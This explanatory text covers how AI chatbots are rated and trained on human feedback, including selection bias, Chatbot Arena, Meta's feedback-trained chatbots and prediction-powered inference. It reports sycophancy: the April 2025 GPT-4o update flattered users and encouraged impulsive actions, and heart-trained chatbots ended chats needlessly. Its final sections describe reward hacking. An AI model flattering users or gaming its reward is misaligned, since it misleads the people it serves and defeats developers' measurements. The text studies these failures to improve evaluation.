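A developer who knows what voters in one setting like can train a model to please them. When Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it cited a high Chatbot Arena score. The announcement mentioned that the score belonged to an experimental chat version, which was not the model Meta released. When Chatbot Arena later tested the released model, it ranked far lower.

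The visitors' votes were still a fair measure of how much they liked the experimental version. The mistake was to treat its score as evidence about a different model. The case doesn't show that tuning made the experimental version worse for ordinary work. Showing that would require testing the same version in another setting, such as a code editor.

Such tuning can exploit reply length. In *PRISM-X*, each extra 100 characters in an opening reply was associated with 1.57 times the odds of a participant choosing it. At those odds, a reply 100 characters longer than an otherwise equal one would be chosen 61 per cent of the time. Opening replies averaged 355 characters for the two fine-tuned chatbots and 306 for the untuned one. Adjusting for length removed much of the advantage of the chatbot tuned to many people, but the one tuned to the individual stayed significantly ahead of the untuned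 chatbot.

Programmers using Copilot Arena also tended to choose longer suggestions, so the preference for length is not limited to chat. A model tuned to write more might therefore gain votes in both settings, although when Chi and colleagues adjusted for length and speed, only models in the middle of the ranking changed places. A website visitor can forget a long answer after voting, but a programmer has to check and maintain every extra line. Votes cast within seconds don't reflect most of that work, even when the code is the programmer's own.

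## Feedback that users volunteer

Most users don't rate the answers they get, so an average of volunteered ratings covers only the people who responded, and they may differ from everyone else.

### How selection changes an average

Suppose a million people ask a chatbot for a letter and 80 per cent of them are satisfied. If 2 per cent of the satisfied users press thumbs-up and 10 per cent of the dissatisfied ones press thumbs-down, the company can expect 16,000 thumbs-up and 20,000 thumbs-down, so only 44 per cent of its feedback is positive. Having more users would not change that percentage if these rates stayed the same.

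In general,

odds of positive feedback = odds that a user is satisfied × (response rate of satisfied users / response rate of dissatisfied users)

Here the odds are 4 × 0.2, or 0.8 thumbs-up for every thumbs-down. The company can't separate the two factors from the clicks alone, because it would also see 44 per cent thumbs-up if only 44 per cent of its users were satisfied and both groups responded equally often.

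Selection distorts a comparison between systems less if it affects them equally. A second system that satisfies 90 per cent of users, with the same response rates, would get 64 per cent positive feedback. The better system still scores higher, but the gap appears to be 20 points instead of 10.

Suppose a third system satisfies only 75 per cent of users but ends its answers with a friendly goodbye, which prompts 4 per cent of the satisfied users to respond. Its feedback is 55 per cent positive, so it scores higher than the first system despite satisfying fewer users. It also scores higher if thumbs-up are counted as a share of all answers, with 3 per cent against the first system's 1.6 per cent. This is an item-by-setting interaction, because collecting ratings through a feedback button raises the scores of systems that encourage satisfied users to press it.

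### Product reviews and laboratory tests

Online reviews are the most familiar volunteered ratings, and they agree only weakly with laboratory tests. De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein (2016), in *Navigating by the stars*, compared average user ratings of 1,272 products in 120 categories with scores from Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products. The data included 344,157 Amazon ratings, about 270 per product, according to The Fiscal Times. CU Boulder (2016), de Langhe's university at the time, reported that when two products had different user ratings, the higher-rated one did better in the objective tests only 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. If both kinds of score follow a normal distribution, 57 per cent implies a correlation of about 0.22.

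Many of the averages came from too few ratings to be informative, but noise is unlikely to explain most of the disagreement. Suppose every product has only five ratings, and the standard deviation is 1.2 stars among ratings of the same product and 0.4 stars among the products' true averages. Removing the noise would then raise the correlation from 0.22 to about 0.37.

De Langhe and colleagues also found that user ratings did not predict resale prices, and that expensive products and premium brands got higher ratings than their test scores would suggest. Shoppers still relied heavily on the average rating, and just as heavily when it came from too few people to be informative.

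The article drew three published replies. Winer and Fader (2016), in *Objective vs. Online Ratings*, called the low correlation unsurprising, partly for statistical reasons. Another critic, Itamar Simonson, challenged the research's premise and its emphasis on objective performance, according to *Star Wars*, the response by de Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein (2016). They answered that their claim was that consumers trust average ratings as a sign of objective performance much more than they should. Köcher and Köcher, in *Should We Reach for the Stars?*, later replicated the poor correlation, so it was probably not peculiar to the original data.

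Simonson's objection matters to anyone choosing a target setting. A vacuum cleaner that picks up slightly less dust in a laboratory may be much easier to carry upstairs, and its owners may reasonably prefer it. Laboratory scores are the right standard for judging how much dust it collects, but they are poor predictors of whether buyers will be happy.

The low correlation also does not show that selection is to blame, because the comparison was between reviewers and a laboratory and left out buyers who never wrote a review. Price, brand and different priorities could produce the same result even if every buyer left a rating. A shop could measure selection directly by asking a random sample of buyers to rate their purchases and comparing the answers with the volunteered reviews of the same products.

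### Biases in reactions to a chatbot

AI developers have a further problem because they may train a system on the feedback as well as read it. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta improved the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main training reward came from a preference model trained on annotators' choices between answers. The team also trained models to predict whether users would, for example, continue the conversation within ten minutes of an answer or press thumbs-up, but found four biases that made these predictions unsuitable as a direct training target.

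| Source of bias | What happened in conversations | What the prediction model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Late feedback | Users often ignored early clarifying replies and gave a thumbs-up to the final, concrete answer | To favour long answers over clarifying questions |
| Friendly endings | Users typically gave a thumbs-up at the end, where thanks and good wishes are common | To favour flattery |
| Type of use | The ratio of positive to negative feedback varied between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation | To recognise the type of use instead of judging the answer |
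| Earlier turns | Earlier messages already showed how satisfied the user was | To rely on the earlier mood instead of the latest answer |

Late feedback would have hurt the tenant. A good assistant might have asked whether the tenant had already written to the landlord, and the answer would have led to a firmer letter. But the tenant would probably have answered the question without rating it, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up would learn to score such questions low. Nie and colleagues do not report the size of any of the four biases, so it is unclear which did the most harm.

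Continuing a conversation is also an ambiguous signal. A user may write again because the answer was interesting or because it needed correcting.

### Why a signal can rank systems well and still be a bad target

In a small study, the models that predicted whether users would continue the conversation and whether they would give a thumbs-up largely agreed with Meta's preference model about which versions of the chatbot were better. This agreement doesn't rule out any of the four biases.

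The type of use and the earlier turns are part of the conversation, so if the systems answer the same prompts, these factors affect every system equally and cancel when a developer compares averages. They also mostly cancel in training when the developer compares several answers to one prompt. But a prediction model that relies on them has learned little about which of those answers is best, so small errors in its scores can decide which one it ranks first.

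Flattery and clarifying questions are part of the answer, so their effects on ratings don't automatically cancel when systems are compared. They do little harm to the comparison if the systems flatter users and ask questions about equally often. Training on the ratings can still do harm in that case, because it reinforces whatever raises the score.

Suppose a model predicts an answer's score by taking its quality and adding 2 if the answer contains a goodbye. System A has an average quality of 1.0, system B has 1.2, and each says goodbye in 1 per cent of its answers. They score 1.02 and 1.22, so the model ranks them correctly. The developer then trains B on the score, and B learns to say goodbye in 30 per cent of its answers. Its average quality falls to 0.9 because some of those goodbyes cut off useful conversations. The model now gives B a score of 1.5, higher than before training, even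 though its answers are worse.

Annotators' preferences can mislead in the same way. The twelfth version of Meta's model won 70.7 per cent of comparisons with its predecessor according to a reward model trained on users' conversations, but only 43.7 per cent according to one trained on conversations from internal testing. When users tried it, the share of days or other periods in which they engaged rose by only 0.05 per cent, and the amount of engagement fell by 2.9 per cent. Nie and colleagues attribute this to excessive optimisation, and afterwards aimed to keep such win rates below 65 per cent.

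Meta still used the predictions of whether users would continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up, but only as additional scores for choosing training examples. In this step, called rejection sampling, models write several answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the best. A biased score can do less damage here because it only affects which of the models' answers are kept, though repeating the step many times could still add up to a large change.

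Even the test with real users involves selection, because Meta measured the amount of engagement only among people who engaged. Suppose five people send 2 messages a week and five send 20, an average of 11. If a new version drives away the light users, the average rises to 20 although nobody sends more messages. Meta also reported the share of people who engaged, which would reveal this loss. Neither measure shows whether people were satisfied or better off.

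### Training on "love" reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes another Meta project, which did put volunteered feedback into the training reward. The team used the heart-shaped "love" reaction that people can add to a message from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1 per cent of messages received one. The team chose this reaction partly because people who used it more on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. A 10-point increase in the percentage of messages with a heart was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of staying, compared with 5 per cent for thumbs-up.

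The researchers trained a model on a million examples to predict whether an answer would get a heart. They raised the share of examples with hearts to 10 per cent and labelled all the others 0. Answers labelled 0 included those that users disliked, those they liked but didn't react to, and those shown to people who never use reactions. The model learned to penalise some justified refusals, since users rarely react warmly when a chatbot declines a request. It was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

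A separate experiment suggested that labelling single answers good or bad produces training data not much worse than pairwise preferences. Han and colleagues took a public preference dataset, kept one answer from each pair and labelled it good or bad based on the annotator's choice. A reward model trained on these labels was only 3 per cent less accurate than one trained on the pairs. But every answer in the experiment had a label, so it tested the format of the feedback and not the effect of users choosing which answers to rate.

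The prediction model forecast reactions well for versions of the chatbot that had not been optimised for hearts. Across ten such earlier versions, its average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in reactions that Meta saw when users tried them. With only ten versions, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, which still indicates a strong relationship. This shows that the model could predict hearts, but not necessarily quality.

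Han and colleagues then trained three chatbots that differed only in the weight of the heart prediction in the reward. The helpfulness and safety rewards had fixed weights of 0.7 and 0.3. Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three, and each chatbot answered at least a million prompts.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
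| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average score from the helpfulness reward model | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The chatbot with the highest weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason, for example by repeatedly saying goodbye to someone typing gibberish. The researchers did not see such repetition from the chatbot with the middle weight, although in one example it answered a greeting by saying how nice the chat had been. Both chatbots trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the one trained without them. This fits the biases Nie and colleagues later described, since people often give a heart as they leave and seldom give one to a question.

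The goodbyes themselves probably account for little of the increase in hearts. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. If the same was true in the test, the additional goodbyes would have raised the number of hearts by only about 2 per cent. Most of the 28 per cent increase must have come from other changes, and Han and colleagues point to a warmer, more cheerful tone. The largest increases were in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

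Greater satisfaction is also unlikely to explain the whole increase. If 80 per cent of the original answers already satisfied people, and satisfied people kept reacting at the same rate, reactions could rise by at most 25 per cent even if every answer became satisfactory. Any further increase would have to come from people becoming more willing to press the heart. Nobody knows what share of the original answers satisfied people, but the higher it was, the less of the increase greater satisfaction could explain.

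The evidence for the 28 per cent rise is much stronger than for the 9.7 per cent rise. The significance tests treated every prompt as independent, although one person can send many prompts and leave several hearts. If having multiple prompts from the same person made the variance 20 per cent larger than the tests assumed, the 9.7 per cent rise would no longer be significant at the 5 per cent level. The 28 per cent rise would remain significant even if the variance were eight times as large.

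Meta assigned users at random and changed only one weight, so the experiment is good evidence that training on hearts caused both the additional reactions and the needless goodbyes. The effect on usefulness is less certain, because the helpfulness scores came from a reward model trained on annotators' preferences, and annotators may undervalue warmth that users enjoy. Asking a random sample of users whether the chatbot had done what they wanted would have been a better check.

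### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of volunteered feedback going wrong is less clear-cut. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

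OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also made other changes, including to how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably added to the sycophancy because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

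The checks before release gave conflicting results. Evaluations on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test (a comparison between randomly assigned versions) seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of OpenAI's release checks tested specifically for sycophancy. The company trusted the users' positive response over the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

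The A/B test was a weak safeguard because it measured some of the same behaviour that training had rewarded. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among what it examines in these tests, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. If flattery earns a thumbs-up during training, it will also earn one during the test. The expert testers were few and had no numbers to support their impression, but their judgements didn't depend on users' clicks.

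Ratings from longer use might have revealed the problem, as they did for warm and cold chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' month-long experiment. But OpenAI recognised it within two days of the full release, while monitoring user feedback and other signals. Volunteered feedback can therefore help expose a fault it helped cause, especially when people write complaints instead of pressing a button.

OpenAI's account is good evidence of what the company changed, what its tests showed and why it released the model, but it cannot establish how much the thumbs signal contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI changed several things at once, described its explanation as an early assessment, and gave no results from a version trained without the signal. The sycophancy might have appeared without the signal, or the signal might have caused it only in combination with the other changes. To find out, OpenAI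 would need to repeat the training with and without the signal, keep everything else the same, and have people judge the answers for sycophancy without knowing which version produced them.

Meta's two papers, which appeared after this account, make the explanation more plausible. The experiment with love reactions shows that giving volunteered feedback a modest weight can change a chatbot's manner, and Nie and colleagues link their finding about thumbs-up at friendly endings to ChatGPT's sycophancy. In *PRISM-X*, too, people gave higher ratings to more sycophantic conversations. But these results come from other models and other kinds of feedback, so they show how the thumbs signal could have affected GPT-4o, but not how much it did.

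### Votes on public answers

People also volunteer ratings when they vote for answers on public websites. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They compared the answers that attracted votes with answers that language models wrote when asked to attract votes. They separately asked annotators to choose between human and AI answers.

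Vote counts mostly depend on how many people see a question, so Zhang and colleagues ranked each answer only against others to the same question and divided the answers into four levels. This removes differences in popularity between questions, but not the advantage of an answer that appeared early, had a famous author or stayed at the top of the page. The researchers therefore treat votes as a measure of engagement on the platform and do not equate them with what people prefer.

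The main comparison used 900 questions, with one human answer at each level of engagement. Language models also wrote an answer for each level. One of these models, DeepSeek, scored every human and AI answer for logic (claims and support), affect (emotion and appeals to values) and expression (memorable or striking wording). On a sample of 100 questions, its scores had rank correlations of at least 0.87 with those of two human annotators. The table gives the rank correlation of each score with the level of engagement for the 565 questions the researchers classed as subjective. The AI answers in the table are DeepSeek's own.

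| | Logic | Affect | Expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers, level based on votes | −0.08 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| AI answers, level requested in the prompt | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

When DeepSeek aimed for more engagement, its answers used more logic, affect and striking expression, with the largest increase in logic. Human answers with more striking expression tended to get more votes, while logic and affect had little relation to votes. All three correlations are small, so most of the variation in votes must come from other features of the answers, the platform or chance.

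The features that language models used to make answers more or less engaging did not predict real votes. A statistical model trained on the AI answers ranked other AI answers almost perfectly, with an average correlation of 0.947 across four language models. On human answers, the correlation was −0.073, and the statistical model picked the answer with the most votes 25.4 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The near-perfect result is partly a product of the design, because a language model asked for four levels of engagement will make the four answers differ consistently. But the design doesn't explain why those differences failed to predict votes.

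Language models did little better at judging existing answers. When four of them ranked human answers to the same question, their average correlations with the votes ranged from −0.127 to 0.182. A developer who replaced users' votes with an AI judge would therefore be measuring something other than what users vote for. Which measure is better depends on the purpose, since a carefully argued answer may be more useful than a witty one with more votes.

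The annotators, 100 university students, each saw 400 pairs, each pairing an AI answer with a human answer to the same question. The researchers hid votes, dates and authors' names, and asked which answer looked more human and which one the student would rather like or endorse. Most students preferred the AI answer in 60.4 per cent of the 134 pairs where the AI had been prompted directly, but most thought it looked more human in only 6.7 per cent of them. When a model rewrote over-explained passages, the preference for AI answers was 67.4 per cent, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the increase could be due to chance.

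These results don't establish that paid students like explicit reasoning and ordinary voters don't, because voters compared human answers with one another, while the students always compared a human answer with an AI one. The students also had to choose in every pair, whereas most people who read an answer online never vote on it. A direct test would show students two human answers with very different numbers of votes, again hiding the votes and the authors' names. If the students usually chose the answer with fewer votes, either their tastes differed from the voters' or the votes depended more on position and reputation than on the text. Randomizing the order of answers on the website would help to distinguish these explanations.

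## Choosing and combining settings

A setting can suit one decision and spoil another, so the choice of setting starts with the decision:

1. State the decision that the ratings serve, and the smallest difference that would change it. "Release B if tenants like its letters at least 0.2 points more than A's" is specific enough. "Find out how people feel about B" is not.
2. Name the target setting, whose ratings would settle the matter if they cost nothing.
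3. Decide which of the four effects would spoil the decision.
4. Choose the cheapest setting in which that effect is absent or too small to matter.
5. Test the choice on a bridging sample, after deciding what result would rule the setting out.
6. Repeat the test when the systems change, because a new system can have faults that the old sample didn't contain.

| Effect | Decisions it can spoil | Decisions it rarely affects |
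|---|---|---|
| Shift | Applying a pass mark; comparing scores from different settings | Choosing between items rated in one setting |
| Compression | Judging whether an improvement is large enough to pay for | Ranking items, given enough ratings |
| Noise | Anything that rests on few ratings | Anything that rests on many independent ratings |
| Reordering | Choosing the best item; training a reward model | Rejecting items far worse than the rest |

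How much reordering is "too small to matter" depends on the difference in step 1. Suppose tenants like system B's letters 0.2 points more than A's, and the annotators' γ terms for whole systems have a standard deviation of 0.1. Even with unlimited ratings, the annotators would rank A above B about 8 per cent of the time. A company that can accept that risk doesn't need a more expensive setting.

### Four cases

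An engineer who wants to know whether a new version of a calling app sounds slightly worse than the old one should use a laboratory, or a crowd that has passed the P.808 checks, and have each listener score both versions. Control over listening conditions matters most here, because a fault that people can't hear through their loudspeakers won't affect the ratings, however many people give them. If the difference between a listener's two scores has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, about 385 pairs of scores give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a loss of 0.1 points. With a standard deviation of 1.0, the engineer needs about 785 pairs. The main risk is spending money on a loss that no customer would hear.

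Rankings of chat assistants for everyday use should be based on ratings from natural use rather than a controlled test. A controlled test can precisely measure how well assistants handle the tester's tasks and still rank them wrongly for people with other tasks. Only the people who made the requests know what they wanted, and it takes weeks to find out whether they tire of an assistant's manner. A company could randomly assign each volunteer an assistant for a month, then ask all of them how well it had done their own work.

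Votes from a public comparison site are a cheaper substitute, provided the company reweights them to match its users' mix of tasks. In the earlier example, system A won 70 per cent of votes on programming and 40 per cent on letters. If 90 per cent of a company's users want letters and the rest want programming, A's reweighted share is 43 per cent. Reweighting doesn't correct for differences in motive between the site's visitors and the company's users, and the comparison between Copilot Arena and Chatbot Arena is too imprecise to show how much those differences matter. With either method, the main risk is that raters reward flattery and confident mistakes, so experts should check the facts in a random sample of answers.

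Patients can judge whether a medical answer is clear and kind, but often not whether it is right. For accuracy and safety, the target is clinicians' considered opinion, so the company should use clinicians who have a written rubric and references and don't know which system wrote each answer. It should also give them time to look things up. Wen and colleagues' readers had three minutes per answer and misjudged more than 40 per cent of the answers. This is another case for a controlled setting, because lay raters may prefer a fluent wrong answer to a correct one full of caveats.

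Clinicians should also count dangerous errors separately, since an average hides them. If they find none in 300 randomly chosen answers, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. The main risk is that clinicians approve answers that patients misunderstand. Asking some patients what they would do next would reveal this.

A reward model for tone needs far more than a few hundred careful ratings, because it has to learn which wording people prefer across thousands of subjects and many kinds of people. Random carelessness among annotators does limited harm, because it mostly shrinks the gaps between the rewards for different answers. With users' permission, the developer could show paid annotators real requests, along with a note on each user's purpose, and ask which of two answers they personally prefer. The answers should differ in tone but not in content, and the annotators should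 resemble the product's users.

The main risk is that training will amplify a taste that annotators share but users don't have or soon lose. Thumbs-up ratings are easy to collect in large numbers, but the GPT-4o update is a reason to use them for monitoring rather than as a reward. OpenAI said afterwards that it would let personality problems block a launch even when A/B tests looked good.

### Designing a bridging sample

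Raters in both settings should judge the same items. For AI answers, the developer needs to save the request, the earlier conversation and the answer, because a system may respond differently to the same request. When users' ratings are the target, the developer can collect them first and then show the saved conversations to annotators.

As in food studies, having the same people rate in both settings isolates the effect of the setting, provided that half of them start in each and they have time to forget their scores. But sometimes a developer also needs to know how the groups differ. A company that plans to buy ratings from crowd workers should find out how those ratings differ from its customers' ratings, and having customers rate in both settings would only show how they behave as crowd workers. The same person also can't rate one answer both as its requester and as a third party.

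Researchers should also balance the order of items within each session to guard against the first-item advantage. Opening every session with a dummy sample is another precaution, according to the European Sensory Network's *An ESN-funded study finds an advantage of home testing*. It helps most when sessions in the two settings differ in length. Items should span the same range of quality in both settings so that range effects don't differ.

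The sample should include close competitors, which the developer has trouble ranking, because they are the most likely to swap places between settings. But to estimate the average difference between settings, the developer needs a random sample of the items of interest. One sample can serve both purposes if the items are weighted. For example, if close competitors are five times as likely as other items to be sampled, each should count one-fifth as much in the average.

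### Estimating shift, scale and reordering

The earlier formula used a single term, γ, for everything a setting does to one item beyond the general shift. With a bridging sample, the developer can split γ into a change of scale and a remainder:

γ(item) = (k − 1) × (θ(item) − m) + δ(item)

Here θ is the item's score in the target setting, m is the average of θ over the items, and k is the scale factor. A k of 0.8 means the cheap setting shrinks the gaps between items by a fifth. The remainder δ can reorder items of similar quality.

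A mixed model can estimate these quantities together. It treats the shift α as a fixed number, and items and raters as random draws from populations whose variances it estimates. Each item gets two random terms: its level in the target setting (θ) and its change in the cheap setting beyond α (γ). Their covariance divided by the variance of θ equals k − 1. Suppose θ has a variance of 0.25, γ has a variance of 0.05 and their covariance is −0.05. Then k is 0.8, compression accounts for 0.01 of γ's variance, and δ accounts for the remaining 0.04, which is a standard deviation of 0.2.

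Estimating k as the slope of the cheap setting's averages on the target setting's averages gives too low a value, because noise in the target averages flattens the line. If the true target averages have a variance of 0.25 and each observed average comes from ten ratings with a standard deviation of 1.0, the noise adds a variance of 0.1. The slope would then be 0.25/0.35, or 0.71, even if the cheap setting didn't compress ratings at all. The mixed model avoids this because it estimates the noise separately.

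Measuring reordering takes a lot of data. Suppose 40 items each get ten ratings per setting from different people, and the differences between each item's two averages have a variance of 0.29. Noise accounts for 0.20 of that, leaving 0.09 for γ, or a standard deviation of 0.3. The 95 per cent interval for that standard deviation runs from zero to about 0.5. With 40 ratings per item in each setting and the same estimate, the interval would be about 0.2 to 0.4. A result of "no significant interaction" from a small bridging sample is therefore only weak evidence that there is no reordering.

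The many-facet Rasch model does a similar job for scores on a scale with a few categories. *Rating the Raters* uses a version with terms for the comment, the survey question, the rater and the response category. A term for the setting can take the question's place:

log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ(item) − λ(setting) − ρ(rater) − τ(k)

In this formula, k is a category, such as 4 on a five-point scale, and P(k) is the probability that the rater chooses it. A higher λ means a more severe setting, and a higher ρ means a more severe rater. The threshold between categories k − 1 and k is τ(k). All the terms are in logits, the units of log-odds.

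This model handles the ends of the scale better than adding points does. Suppose the four thresholds of a five-point scale are at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. A setting one logit more generous raises an average of 3.0 to about 3.9, but an average of 4.8 only to about 4.9. Analysts can convert the results back into scores on the original scale. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) does this for essays with a "fair average", the expected score from a rater of average severity.

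To put cheap ratings on the target's scale, an analyst can estimate the items' values from the target ratings, hold those values fixed, and then estimate the cheap raters' severity. *Rating the Raters* uses this method, called anchoring, to place nine language models on a hatefulness scale that human annotators had established. When an analyst fits the two groups separately, as in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), each fit has its own zero, so the analyst has to shift one scale by a constant before comparing positions across them.

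The basic model has no interaction between item and setting, so to detect whether the setting changes the order of the items, the developer must add a term for each combination of the two. If no rater works in both settings, the model also cannot separate a severe setting from severe raters unless the developer assumes that the two groups of raters are equally severe on average. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that common versions assume a rater's severity is constant across the people being assessed and independent of the order of rating. The second assumption would fail if raters became more or less severe as they tired.

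Agreement among raters doesn't show that the rating scale works. In *Rating the Raters*, the language models agreed well about whether comments called for violence (Krippendorff's alpha 0.758), yet the thresholds between the response categories came out in the wrong order.

### Correcting many cheap ratings with a few target ratings

Suppose a company wants to know the average rating that users would give a chatbot's answers. It has one annotator's rating for each of N randomly chosen answers. For n other random answers, the bridging sample, it has both an annotator's rating c and a user's rating t. The corrected estimate is

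mean of the N cheap ratings + mean of (t − c) over the n bridging answers

The first part estimates the annotators' average. The second estimates the users' average minus the annotators' average. When the company adds them, the annotators' average cancels, however biased it is. The two parts come from different answers, so their variances add:

variance ≈ σc²/N + σd²/n

where σc is the standard deviation of the annotators' ratings and σd that of the differences t − c. Survey statisticians have long known this as the difference estimator. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, extended the idea to other quantities, with a machine's predictions as the cheap ratings.

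The users' ratings alone would have a variance of σt²/n, where σt is their standard deviation. With plenty of cheap ratings, the correction is more precise whenever σd is smaller than σt. If ρ is the correlation between the two ratings of an answer, this requires

ρ > σc / (2σt)

Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, give an equivalent condition.

For example, suppose σt = 1.0, σc = 1.2, ρ = 0.8, N = 5,000 and n = 200. Then σd² = 1.00 + 1.44 − 1.92 = 0.52, and the variance of the corrected estimate is 0.0003 + 0.0026 = 0.0029. The 200 user ratings alone would give a variance of 0.0050, so the correction makes them as informative as 346 user ratings. If ρ were only 0.3, σd² would be 1.72, and the corrected estimate would have a higher variance than the user ratings alone.

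*PPI++* (2023) removes this danger in large samples by giving the cheap ratings a weight w, which leads to

mean of t + w × (mean of the N cheap ratings − mean of c on the bridging answers)

Setting w to 1 gives the simple correction, and setting it to 0 uses the users' ratings alone. The best value is ρσt / (σc(1 + n/N)), or 0.64 in the example. The table shows how many user ratings alone would match the precision of the 200 user ratings combined with the 5,000 cheap ones.

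| Correlation between annotators' and users' ratings | Simple correction | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 113 | 219 |
| 0.6 | 189 | 306 |
| 0.8 | 346 | 520 |
| 0.9 | 592 | 904 |

Chen, Guo and Li (2026) give a rule of thumb in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*. With the best weight and plenty of cheap ratings, the number of target ratings needed falls by about ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the cheap and target ratings. A correlation of 0.8 would reduce the number by 64 per cent. In Numaya and colleagues' study, third parties' ratings had rank correlations with users' of only 0.14 and 0.35, which would reduce it by about 2 and 12 per cent. The correction may therefore help very little when outsiders' ratings are used to estimate users' opinions.

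The saving also has to cover the cost of the cheap ratings. With a correlation of 0.8 and the best division of the budget, the weighted correction saves money only if a user's rating costs more than about 4 times as much as an annotator's. For the simple correction in the example, a user's rating must cost about 21 times as much. If the company already has the cheap ratings, or an AI judge supplies them for almost nothing, cost is a much smaller obstacle.

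The company has to estimate the weight from the bridging sample, which adds error when that sample is small. Song and colleagues cite a result showing that, for normally distributed data, the weighted version improves on the target ratings alone only if the size of the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of bridging answers. The threshold is 0.07 for 200 answers and 0.35 for 10.

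### Prediction-powered inference in AI evaluation

In AI evaluation, the cheap rater is usually another AI system. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested the method on six collections of machine translations with human scores. They hid most of the human scores and tried to recover the differences between translation systems. The 95 per cent confidence intervals from an AI judge alone contained the true difference only about 30 per cent of the time. Intervals corrected with the remaining human scores contained it about 95 per cent of the time and were still narrower than intervals from those human scores alone.

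In a comparison of two systems, the saving depends on how well the judge predicts the difference between their answers to the same request. A judge can correlate well with people's scores by scoring answers to easy requests higher, and still be of little help in the comparison. Gao and colleagues also found that it was nearly always better for people to score both systems on the same sentences. Using different sentences raised the variance of the human-only comparison by 16 to 181 per cent on average, depending on the collection. In simulations with few human scores, the standard corrected test produced too many false positives, and a permutation test was more reliable. All six collections consist of translations, so the savings may differ for chat.

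Earlier work, including a 2025 paper by Boyeau and colleagues, applied the approach to win rates and Bradley–Terry scores. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to public comparison sites, where there are often too few votes to settle a ranking. In October 2026, for example, the confidence range for the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard ran from 1st to 29th place.

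Such sites choose some pairs of models more often than others, partly in response to earlier votes. Sargent and colleagues weight each vote by the inverse of the probability that the site would choose that pair, and add an AI judge's predictions. In their synthetic experiments, this method cut costs by up to 53 per cent without losing precision. They also prove that the site must keep asking people to vote on some randomly chosen pairs unless the judge is perfect.

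The method depends more on how the developer chooses the bridging answers than on how good the cheap ratings are. Song and colleagues show that if the chance of having a target rating depends on the rating itself, every version of the method gives biased estimates, and so do the target ratings alone. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings have this problem. To correct annotators' scores towards users' opinions, a company needs to ask a random sample of users and persuade most of them to answer. It also needs to keep the bridging ratings out of the AI judge's training data, because otherwise the judge's errors will look smaller on the bridging sample than they are elsewhere.

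### Why a correction can fail after training

The correction is an average over the answers the system gave when the developer collected the bridging sample, so it can become wrong once training changes the system's answers. Suppose annotators score flattering answers 0.8 points higher than users do and agree with users about all others. If 5 per cent of answers are flattering before training, the average gap is 0.04 points, and the developer subtracts it. If training on the annotators' preferences then raises the share of flattering answers to 60 per cent, the gap grows to 0.48 points, and the corrected average is 0.44 points too high.

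Subtracting 0.04 from every reward before training wouldn't have helped, because training depends only on differences between rewards. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) likewise treats a constant error as harmless.

If the developer corrected flattering answers separately, the correction would be imprecise, because a bridging sample of 200 answers would contain only about ten of them. With σd² at 0.52, the estimated gap of 0.8 would have a margin of error of about 0.45. The sample would contain no evidence about a kind of answer that the system never gave before training.

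In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define reward hacking as a case where the reward used in training (the proxy) correlates with the true reward on the original system's behaviour, but optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was at the start. They found this pattern in four realistic settings, including RLHF. They also proved that a suitable penalty for moving away from the original behaviour guarantees a minimum improvement in the true reward, and that a stronger initial correlation allows a weaker penalty.

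Checking the correlation between proxy and true reward again after training isn't enough to rule out reward hacking. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), the correlation was lower in fully trained systems than early in training but mostly still high, and reward hacking occurred anyway. Comparing the average levels of the two rewards can reveal more. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 during training while its true reward stayed near zero. Its answers grew by 87 words on average. That proxy was not a model of human ratings, so the size of the gap doesn't indicate how large a gap to expect in preference training.

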